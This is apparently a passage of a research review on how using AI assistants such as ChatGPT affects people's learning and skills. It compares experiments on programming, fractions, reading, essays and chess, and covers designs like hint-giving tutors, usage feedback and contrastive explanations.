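*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) describes a smaller experiment that came closer to measuring reasoning. In it, 91 university students researched nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT-3.5 or Google, then made a recommendation and justified it. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort and gave weaker justifications. Unlike Melumad and Yun, Stadler and colleagues did not find that ChatGPT made people's answers significantly more alike, though a difference would be harder to detect with 91 people. ChatGPT-3.5 was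 far weaker than current assistants, so part of the gap in justifications may come from what it told the students.

*Search or Chat?* (2026) found no difference between people who learned about long-debated topics with a search engine and those who used a chatbot, either in how far they expanded their arguments or in how critically they reflected. Exploratory analysis did find differences by strength of attitude and by intellectual humility. People often already have opinions on such topics and know some of the arguments, so they depend less on the tool to show them how the subject is laid out than a beginner in gardening does.

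All of these comparisons measured results soon after the session. *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) used daily diaries to follow people through eight days of informal learning. Those using ChatGPT let the tool select more of the information for them than those using Google did, and they felt less in control. This suggests that people continue to leave the selection to the assistant outside a single experiment, but feeling less in control doesn't necessarily mean they understood less.

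### Which work is safe to hand over

People seem to lose fairly little by looking up details instead of memorizing them. They forget some of the details but can usually find them again, and they may learn something else better in the meantime. Having the choosing, comparing and connecting done for them probably reduces their understanding more, though the evidence is thinner. It comes mostly from what people wrote shortly after using a summary, and *Search or Chat?* suggests the opposite. Searching for its own sake has little benefit, since people who searched for single facts learned less than those who were given them.

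Much still depends on what the person is trying to learn, as with the student and the graphs, and on what kind of tool takes over the work. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* points out that calculators follow exact rules that anyone can look up, so people collectively still understood arithmetic after they began using them. A language model's advice follows no such rules, so the user has to judge it each time.

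People also can't leave all the facts to the machine and keep only the understanding. The programmer with the slow analysis of 200 texts can look up in a few seconds how to start several processes, but only after thinking of processes. Sparrow's participants remembered the folder better than the fact, which was enough because they knew there was a fact to look for. Someone who has only ever been told "use a thread pool" doesn't know that processes are another option to look up.

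## How people perform alone after using an AI assistant

People who don't know what to look up will probably struggle once the assistant is gone. Researchers have begun to test predictions like this by giving an assistant to some people but not others, then having everyone work alone. One of these experiments closely resembles the case of the programmer who learns asynchronous code from finished answers.

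### Fifty-two developers and a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers to learn Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming that none of them had used. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half of them had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant.

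Developers who had used the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, and those who hadn't averaged about 67%. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The difference is large, at 0.74 standard deviations. In a random pair with one developer from each group, the one who had used the assistant would score lower about 70% of the time.

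The quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding bugs. It had no questions on writing code, because a programmer can easily look up the syntax. The gap was widest on the questions about finding bugs. Developers without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this helped the developers learn.

The assistant saved little time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. However, four of the 26 developers without it failed to finish the second task, while everyone with it finished. Newer AI agents, which edit the code themselves, would probably save more time. Shen and Tamkin expect that people using these agents would also learn less, since they would not have to work out what to ask.

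The developers were paid a flat $150 and told to finish as fast as possible, which may have encouraged them to paste in code. But Shen and Tamkin took unusual care to keep the comparison group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. For the main experiment, the researchers moved to a platform where they could check the screen recordings.

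### Fractions, reading and puzzles

Liu and colleagues studied skills that most adults already have. In their first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The group that had started with GPT-5 solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the other group.

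The true gap is probably smaller. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But people with the assistant could meet this requirement by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weakest people stayed in the AI group. In the extreme case, where none of the excluded people could have solved any of the last three problems, including them would have made the averages 55% with AI and 54% without.

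Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people. This time they screened everyone on three easy problems before anyone had help, and excluded about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. People who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. This difference is 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the 0.45 in the first experiment, and is the better estimate.

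The third experiment tested 168 people, after exclusions, on practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Those who had access to GPT-5 for the first five questions got 76% of the last three right, compared with 89% for the others, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) used a task that people get better at within an hour. The 124 participants had to put six objects in order using five logical clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, and then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI, a button that revealed the correct place of one object and deducted a small number of points. This is about as directive as an answer can be, since it gives no reason why the object belongs there.

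On average, people without the button improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those who had to pay more for help by 1.66, and those who could get it cheaply by 1.32. The erosion view predicts this order, but the difference between cheap help and none passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, p < 0.10). In the final round, all the groups were about equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had had none. Also, 33 of the 82 people who had the button never pressed it, which dilutes the comparison.

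### Students who learned more with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing). The students had 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in some rooms could use ChatGPT, again with GPT-4o, and students in other rooms could not. Supervisors watched both groups. All the students then answered five questions without aids.

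Students without access to ChatGPT got 56% of the questions right, and access added about 7 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations. (Contractor and Reyes reported 0.27 in a July 2026 version.) About a third of the students with access never opened ChatGPT, so the gain for those who did was probably larger, at around 0.41 standard deviations.

Cheating may explain some of the gain, since students with ChatGPT broke the test rules more often. The gain fell to 0.24 standard deviations when Contractor and Reyes excluded students whom supervisors had caught cheating, and to 0.15 when they excluded those who admitted to it.

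The fixed time probably matters more. Both groups worked for nearly the whole 35 minutes, but the students with ChatGPT spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. They used any time ChatGPT saved them to keep working on the topic. At home, a student who finishes early may well stop. Contractor and Reyes make the same point and do not conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

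These students and Shen and Tamkin's developers used the same model for up to 35 minutes and took a test straight afterwards, but the students gained and the developers lost. One difference is that the researchers asked the students to learn and gave them a prize-draw ticket for each correct answer, while the developers had every reason to hurry. Knowing that a test was coming also protected the participants who offloaded the most in Grinschgl and colleagues' pattern-copying experiments.

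The experiments also differ in which work the assistant took over. Developers without AI spent their time fixing errors and then answered questions about errors. Students without AI spent more of their time writing and then answered questions about facts, for which reading is probably better preparation. People may learn well from what an assistant explains to them but learn little about whatever they would otherwise have practised. This would reconcile the two results, but neither experiment tested it.

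The Middlebury result is not the only exception. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments in which people learned with AI and were then tested without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many experiments in this field use tutors that hold back answers or guide the student in other ways, so the average is weak evidence about assistants that give the answer first, but it is evidence against the claim that people always learn less with AI.

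### Why asking for explanations may not be the cause

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the developers who had the assistant into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then left all the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
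| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, and developers with no assistant averaged about 67%. The closeness of the last two averages does not necessarily mean that people lose nothing as long as they ask for explanations.

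The developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more motivated or more able to begin with. Suppose that half of all developers are highly motivated and would score 80% without AI, while the other half would score 54%. These figures are invented, but they match the 67% average of the group without AI. If the motivated half of the AI group scores 69%, the assistant has lowered their score by 11 points, even though they still beat that average.

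The two people in the last row took finished code, as the people in the first row did, but then questioned the assistant until they understood it. Two people are too few to prove anything, but they illustrate how someone can start from a directive answer and ask for a map of the domain afterwards.

In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people reported how they had used GPT-5. The 189 who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems when they later worked alone. The 82 who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. The groups had scored about equally well on the easy problems at the start, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that they began with similar skill and motivation.

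The results of a third group cast doubt on this. Thirty-seven people said they had not used the assistant at all, and the chat logs mostly confirm their account. They solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the comparison group, which had also worked alone. GPT-5 is very unlikely to have helped them, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined from the beginning, though three easy problems had not shown it. Their lead is slightly larger than the 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

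Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read the students' chats. Most students who used ChatGPT worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, but 9%, or about six students, had it do the work for them. With ChatGPT, these students wrote much better essays than the comparison group (by 1.5 standard deviations). A week later, without it, their essays were slightly worse than the comparison group's. Because so few students were involved, this is only weak support for the division-of-labour view.

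Wu and colleagues came closest to measuring what Fan calls A, the share of the thinking that the user does. They recorded the share of time on each puzzle that people spent working alone before asking for help. People who worked alone for a larger share of the time improved more, though the link was barely distinguishable from zero (0.125, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.246). The number of times they asked for help made no difference. This fits the division-of-labour view too, but again people chose when to ask for help. To find out whether the form of help matters, researchers have to assign it at random, as Bastani and colleagues did in Turkish high schools.

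### A week, 45 days and four weeks

A test straight after the session is a poor guide to lasting knowledge. Contractor and Reyes brought 205 of their students back about a week later for unannounced tests. Students who had had access to ChatGPT answered about 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for the others, a difference of 0.21 standard deviations. They also wrote better essays without help, by 0.24 standard deviations. Both results just miss significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068 and 0.083). Nobody broke the rules this time, so cheating cannot explain them.

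In 2025 André Barcaui, of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, reported an experiment in which he randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. According to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch*, the ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10, compared with 6.85 for the others.

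This is the best evidence so far that a loss can last. If ChatGPT also let the students finish sooner, as the headline suggests, some of the gap may come from less study time. That would help explain why the Middlebury students, whose time was fixed, did not lose anything. The reason for the gap hardly matters to a teacher, because the ChatGPT students know less either way.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed these items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it.

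In this study, people's ability to spot fake news in new items just after using the chatbot was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The figure spread as a 15.3% decline. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline from before the study started, which is a different comparison. The MIT Media Lab's project page more carefully describes it as a decline in performance immediately after using AI.

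People's accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, because by then they had not used the chatbot for two weeks. It fell by 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, which could easily be chance (interval −15.3 to 1.7). So Rani and colleagues have good evidence that four weeks of corrections taught people nothing lasting about spotting fakes, but weaker evidence that people got worse.

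The study also had no comparison group working without the chatbot. People may have been tired by the end of each session or bored by the third. The researchers also spread the 49 items over the sessions, so the later fake items may have been harder. Boredom alone doesn't explain the results very well, because accuracy fell on the fake items but held steady on the real ones.

Rani and colleagues also sorted people by how they talked about the experience, and 18 of the 67 moved from scepticism to saying the AI had taught them something. The sorting is loose, though, since the same participant's remarks appear as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

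### Practice records over several years

These experiments can't show the effects of years of daily AI use. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries after an error.

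After ChatGPT came out, users with more of these traces improved less in the site's contests. A one-standard-deviation increase in traces was associated with about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. The link was significant only among users who were not on the entry lists of two elite competitions that ban AI. Among newer entrants to one of these competitions, those who had moved further towards the AI-like style were on teams that did somewhat better (p = 0.055).

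Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise more and exclude those who use it to avoid practice. This is plausible, but the traces are ambiguous, because a programmer who picks easy problems will also solve most of them at the first attempt and will learn slowly with or without AI. The timing of the change in style also does not closely match the release of ChatGPT or of GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant. Finally, Codeforces contests are unsupervised, so a rating there may reflect some help from AI.

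*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) avoids the last problem by comparing supervised with unsupervised work on a mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems, which AI could solve for them, fell steadily relative to their time on graph problems, which it could not easily solve. The relative drop reached 11.6% by the end of the period and occurred only in unsupervised work. If students had become better at word problems or stopped caring about them, their times in supervised tests should also have changed, but they did not. Fan, who reports a data set of 3.2 million interactions, also reports that students did worse on supervised retention tests. Missed practice is the simplest explanation, although the study was not an experiment.

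Professionals have sometimes kept their gains from an AI tool when working without it. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers an AI drafting tool. In a later task without it, the senior lawyers did better than lawyers who had never had the tool. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that call centre staff who had used an AI assistant still worked faster during its outages than they had before it arrived. But in another study, endoscopists found fewer growths on their own after AI came into their clinics, so experience does not reliably protect against losing skill.

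### Essays and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, has probably received the most attention of any study on this subject. Fifty-four volunteers wrote essays while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used Google, and 18 used neither. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and many of them could not quote accurately from an essay they had just finished. Eighteen of the volunteers returned for a later session and swapped conditions. Those who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided still showed weaker connections than practised unaided writers.

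Klement, in *Your brain on ChatGPT*, a blog post that shares the paper's title, calls the small number of people the study's main weakness. The last session is weaker still, with only nine people in each group. Those who had just lost ChatGPT were also writing alone for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so several times, and this difference in practice could by itself have affected the results. As with satnav and the hippocampus, lower brain activity is not damage. The recordings show that people who let ChatGPT write for them were doing less, as expected, but they are poor evidence that anyone lost an ability.

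### What a low score can mean

A person who does badly without the assistant may have missed some practice, may never have formed a mental model of the subject, or may just be less willing to try. These causes would need different remedies, and most of these studies cannot show which remedy is needed.

Deskilling is the least likely explanation in the short experiments, because people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes and the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study had no previous knowledge of Trio to lose.

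In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people who had lost the assistant did worse partly because they gave up on more problems and partly because they made more mistakes on those they attempted. In the first experiment, they skipped 20% of the final problems, and the others skipped 11%. They solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, and the others solved about 83%. The equivalent figures for attempted problems were 79% and 83% in the second experiment, and 83% and 90% for the reading questions.

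Those mistakes may also come from low effort. Liu and colleagues told people that wrong answers carried no penalty and did not affect their pay, so someone annoyed at losing the assistant could guess and move on. Missed practice explains the mistakes on the fraction problems equally well, because the other group had just done a dozen of them by hand. But an adult learns very little about reading from five test passages, so on the reading questions the people who had lost the assistant were probably not trying as hard. Paying people for correct answers in the final round would be a simple way to check. Wu and colleagues paid for correct answers, and their groups ended up equally accurate.

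If lost effort is the main cause, the gaps have little to do with knowing how a subject is laid out.

Mental models are harder to test for. Shen and Tamkin's questions on concepts and bugs come fairly close, as do the unaided essays at Middlebury. Most of the other tests use the same kind of problem that people have just practised, which someone can solve with a memorised rule. Kieras and Bovair found the clearest sign of a mental model in people's shortcuts rather than in whether they got the procedure right. A similar test for Shen and Tamkin's developers would be a program for which Trio is the wrong choice. Only those who understood why asynchronous code is fast, and had not just learned the commands, should notice. Fan describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned or how well they could apply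 it elsewhere.

The evidence is mixed on the erosion view's further claim that people cannot tell what they are failing to learn. Shen and Tamkin's developers without AI correctly said they had learned more. The Middlebury students with ChatGPT learned more than the others but did not rate their knowledge higher. The students without ChatGPT thought it would have raised their second-session scores by about 25 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect.

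The size of the effects is uncertain too. With 26 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.56 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it. Two estimates fell by more than half when the researchers improved their studies. Shen and Tamkin found a gap of 1.7 standard deviations in their last pilot study, which had 20 people, and 0.74 in the main study. Liu and colleagues' estimate for fractions fell from 0.45 to 0.20 once they fixed the exclusions. Fan cites a review of 56 studies of AI and learning, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet a minimum standard.

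Even so, the losses are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Two research teams found them in programming, arithmetic and reading with randomly assigned groups, and Barcaui found one that remained after six weeks. Losses seem most likely when people are in a hurry, take the finished answer, and are then tested on what they skipped. The Middlebury students had time to spare and a reason to learn, and most of those who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. Many people who ask an assistant for help at work are probably more like the developers. The table lists the main results, with the sample sizes after exclusions.

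| Study | People and task | AI | When they worked alone | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers, new Python library | GPT-4o | At once | 50% after using AI, 67% without (−0.74 SD) |
| Liu and colleagues, first | 305 adults, fractions | GPT-5 | At once | 57% v 74% (−0.45 SD), inflated by exclusions |
| Liu and colleagues, second | 585 adults, fractions | GPT-5 | At once | 71% v 77% (−0.20 SD) |
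| Liu and colleagues, third | 168 adults, reading | GPT-5 | At once | 76% v 89% (−0.42 SD) |
| Wu and colleagues | 124 adults, logic puzzles | Simulated helper | At once | Equal accuracy, but slower after cheap help |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students, unfamiliar topic | GPT-4o | At once, then after a week | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD |
| Barcaui | 120 students, coursework | ChatGPT | After 45 days | 5.75 v 6.85 out of 10 |
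| Rani and colleagues | 67 adults, judging news | GPT-4o | Three sessions in four weeks | 15.3 points lower just after AI use, week 4 v week 0; no group without AI |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54 volunteers, essays | ChatGPT | Later session, 18 people | Weaker brain connections |
| Yao | 10,419 programmers, contests | Inferred from records | Over several years | 18 fewer rating points per SD of AI-like practice, outside elite contests |

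## Which forms of AI answer preserve the user's understanding?

Only experiments that assign the form of help at random can show whether explanations help people learn or better learners tend to ask for them. If people learn more from one kind of help than from another, as the division-of-labour view predicts, the assistant's design matters as well as the user's habits.

### Hints instead of answers

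*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, run at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher went over a topic, then the pupils practised on exercises and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the exercises.

Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of the answer. These scores come from an earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and are adjusted for pupils' previous grades and for differences between classes.

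| | Books only | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 64% |
| Exam score, no help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17% in relative terms. The exam loss was about 0.2 standard deviations, the same as in Liu and colleagues' second experiment with fractions.

GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but pupils had its help while practising, and one who needed five hints to reach a solution may have earned the same mark as one who needed none. On the exam, its users scored 0.4 percentage points lower than the textbook group, with a 95% interval from about 3 points lower to 2 points higher. So GPT Tutor probably did little harm, but its users learned only about as much as they would have from a textbook.

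The two assistants also differed in accuracy. GPT Tutor's instructions contained the correct solution to every exercise and the teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had neither. When the researchers gave it each of the 57 exercises ten times, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its users might have done badly on the exam because its wrong answers confused them.

Bastani and colleagues checked whether pupils did worse on exam problems that matched the exercises GPT Base got wrong. The model's reasoning errors lowered practice scores badly but had no significant effect on exam scores. The result for arithmetic errors is less clear. The simplest explanation for the lack of effect on exams is that many pupils copied the answers, right or wrong, and learned little from them. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" A current model would get nearly all of these exercises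 right, so pupils who copied from it would score better in practice, but there is no reason to think they would do better on the exam.

Neither group with AI judged its own learning accurately. The GPT Base pupils did not think they had learned less than the others, and the GPT Tutor pupils thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. This supports the erosion view's claim that people cannot feel the loss, though the experiments with adults gave mixed results on this.

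People can learn more with AI help than with no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, people who practised maths with help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people without help. The Turkish pupils without AI still had a teacher and a textbook, which are harder to improve on than no help.

### Telling people how they use the assistant

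Maier and colleagues tried to make people want the full answer less while leaving it available. In August 2026 they gave 704 adults in Britain ten fraction problems, followed by a six-question test without help. Everyone outside a comparison group had an assistant that explained how to approach each problem and gave the full answer only on request.

Some people also received feedback after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding, but it never told them to ask for less help. A chart placed their work on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant".

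Other people earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no help or only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Another group got both the feedback and the points.

| | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test score without help |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
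| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the full answer (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half (1.51). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and odds ratios can make a modest difference sound large. Average test scores with and without feedback differed by five or six percentage points, or about a third of a question on a six-question test.

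The evidence for both effects is also fairly weak. Maier and colleagues had planned one-sided tests in advance, and both results were significant (p = 0.026 and 0.030). With two-sided tests, both p-values would have been just above the usual 5% threshold. People with feedback did about as well as people who had no assistant, so the feedback, like the hints in Turkey, may have prevented a loss without adding anything.

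The plain assistant did not significantly lower test scores, unlike the one in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Scores may have held up because people had to ask for the full answer, and only 39% of those with the plain assistant ever did. But everyone also knew that a test was coming and saw the correct solution after each problem, and either of these could have kept scores from falling too.

The points scheme did not significantly change how often people asked for full answers or how well they did on the test. People in the scheme used the assistant on fewer problems, even though asking for guidance lost them no points. When they used it, they asked for the full answer 63% of the time, compared with 51% for people who received feedback. They seem to have become wary of the assistant in general, while people who received feedback became more selective about what they asked for.

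Maier and colleagues' points had no cash value, and a price in real money may work better. In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, where points were worth money, people who had to pay more per hint asked for about half as many (an average of 3.3, against 6.7), though this difference passed only a lenient statistical test. When they later worked alone, they were about 25 seconds faster per puzzle than people who had paid less.

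No trial in Fan's review randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves, but Maier and colleagues came close by keeping the assistant the same and trying to change only how people used it. After asking for one full answer, people asked for another the next time in 70% of cases without feedback and 56% with it.

### Comments on a person's own attempt

An assistant can also wait until the person has tried something before helping. In *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?*, Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025) studied 329 students in a twelve-week design and programming course in Australia. The students wrote study materials, such as multiple-choice questions, and received AI comments on their drafts. One group received directive comments, another received reflective comments, and a third received a mixture. On a question about web design, a directive comment supplied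 better wording, while a reflective comment read, "Could slight rewording enhance clarity for those unfamiliar with media queries?"

Students revised 21% of their drafts after directive comments, 12% after reflective comments and 28% after a mix of the two. The difference between the mixed and directive groups was not significant, and the mixed comments were also much longer. The finished materials were about equally good in all three groups.

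The experiment shows that people often leave their work unchanged when an assistant only asks questions, although some may have considered the questions and decided that nothing needed changing. A student can also count as having revised by pasting in suggested wording, which takes seconds. Nobody took a test without the AI, so the experiment cannot show who learned most.

People may also ignore help that they have to start themselves. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) compares three ways of giving students AI help with their work. Students took up about 14% of the AI's comments when they only received them, and about 26% when the platform had them choose suggestions, judge their relevance and discuss them. When a conversation with the AI was optional, they took up 0.1%. The groups' confidence differed by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale. An assistant's user can always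 ask for reasons and alternatives, but the low figure for optional conversations suggests that few will do so unprompted.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, tested AI coaching in empathic communication. Each of 968 American adults had three four-minute text conversations with an AI that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job. Between conversations, some people received comments from an AI coach on what they had written, some watched two short videos, some did both, and some did neither.

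A language model then scored the conversations for things like encouraging the other person to say more and not giving unwanted advice. Compared with no training, the coach raised scores by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55, and the two together by 1.26. The coach's full suggested phrases turned up in only 1.3% of conversations in the coach-only group, so people had not just memorised lines. Human judges generally preferred the conversations the model scored higher.

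This effect is much larger than the others, but the comparison group received no teaching. The coach taught the behaviours that the scoring rewarded, and the later conversations took place in the same session. No group had the AI write its replies, so the experiment shows that coaching teaches people something, but not that it teaches more than finished answers would.

One of its results suggests why comments on an attempt might be useful. After their conversations, 87% of people thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring model rated only 9% that highly. People can't ask for help with a mistake they don't know they are making, but a coach who sees their attempt can point it out.

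Attempting an answer may matter more than how the feedback is worded. In *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (2025), students had to explain their answers and say how confident they were, and the type of feedback they then received made no significant difference to their midterm results. Explaining an answer may make students do most of the useful thinking, but the study could not test this because it compared types of feedback.

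### Pointing out a decision without making it

Some of the redesigned navigation aids left the choice of turn to the traveller. An AI system can similarly warn people that a decision is important without telling them what to choose. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical, and in still others they had no help.

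Seeing the best move helped players most at the critical moment, but they made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. One admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." A bare warning improved the critical move less, but it also improved the moves after it. Players did better with either kind of help than with none.

The experiment did not test whether anyone became worse at chess. Players may have lost track of their own plans, or a move they had not worked out themselves may have led to a position they did not understand. A programmer who pastes in code for a thread pool and then has to change the program could have the same difficulty.

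### Answers that show the alternatives

The research closest to domain maps studied other designs, beginning with systems that recommend a decision and explain it. In 2022 Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina gave people simulated AI advice on nutrition. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better choices at the time but did not learn from it, while those who saw only the explanation had to reach their own conclusion and did learn. Tim Miller later proposed that systems should give evidence for and against the options a person is considering, instead of recommending one.

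People can easily skip the explanation that comes with an answer. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a person who, while playing the board game Othello with an AI assistant, wrote "[W]here?!" and then "now?" four times. The assistant named a square and often added a general principle, but the player never responded to the reasons or mentioned the state of the board.

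Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, thought the content of the explanations was also at fault. A doctor considering medicine B learns little from a list of medicine A's advantages, because the list omits what is wrong with B. They therefore trained a model to predict which wrong choice an ordinary person was likely to make, and had the AI explain why its own choice was better than that one.

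In their experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for invented characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The usual kind of explanation recommended pilates and listed everything in its favour: it suits her fitness level, serves both her goals, and takes place indoors in a group. The contrasting explanation said that many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for muscle, but that pilates is much better for flexibility.

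Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 with their assigned form of help, then five more alone. The scores below are adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with reasons in its favour | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, after they had made it | 43% |
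| Contrast with the choice most people would make | 47% |

People who saw the contrast with the likely choice did significantly better, by 0.35 standard deviations, than those who saw one-sided reasons, and their choices while they had the AI were no worse. The last five tasks involved new characters, so nobody could succeed by repeating an earlier answer. This makes the test a better measure of a mental model than one in which people drive the same route twice.

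The difference was less than half a question out of five, and people took the test immediately after the help. People who saw one-sided reasons also scored higher than people without AI, but not significantly after correcting for multiple comparisons. Practising such choices without any information about the exercises probably teaches little.

This comes close to testing directive answers against domain maps. But both groups received a recommendation with reasons, so neither got a directive answer alone, and the contrast covered only one of the six alternatives. None of these trials gives one group only an instruction and another a full domain map, then tests what each understands without help.

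A domain map can also be visual. Two prototypes from 2023, Graphologue and Sensecape, turn a language model's replies into diagrams. In a study with 12 people, Sensecape helped participants explore more topics, but this does not necessarily mean they understood those topics better.

Older research on concept maps, which are diagrams that join ideas with labelled lines, is more informative. In 2018 Noah Schroeder and colleagues combined 142 results from this research. On average, students who studied ready-made maps outperformed their comparison groups by 0.43 standard deviations, and students who drew their own outperformed theirs by 0.72. The comparison groups varied, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. They suggest that people can learn from a finished map, though perhaps less than from making one. That difference would fit Melumad and Yun's finding that people learned less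 from a summary than from web links.

### The slow program, three more ways

For the program that makes 200 web requests, an assistant could explain the problem without recommending anything:

> Programs are slow because they wait or because they compute. Each of your requests takes about 0.3 seconds, and your program spends nearly all of that time waiting for a server before it sends the next request. Threads and asynchronous code let a program wait for many things at once, while separate processes let it compute several things at once.

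It could recommend threads and contrast them with a likely mistake:

> Use a pool of about twenty threads. Your program is waiting for servers, so threads will speed it up as much as several processes would, with less overhead. Splitting the work among processes, as many people would, is the right choice for a program that is busy computing.

Or it could give the case for and against each option:

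> - **A thread pool** needs little change to your code and is fast enough for 200 requests, but is less suitable for many thousands.
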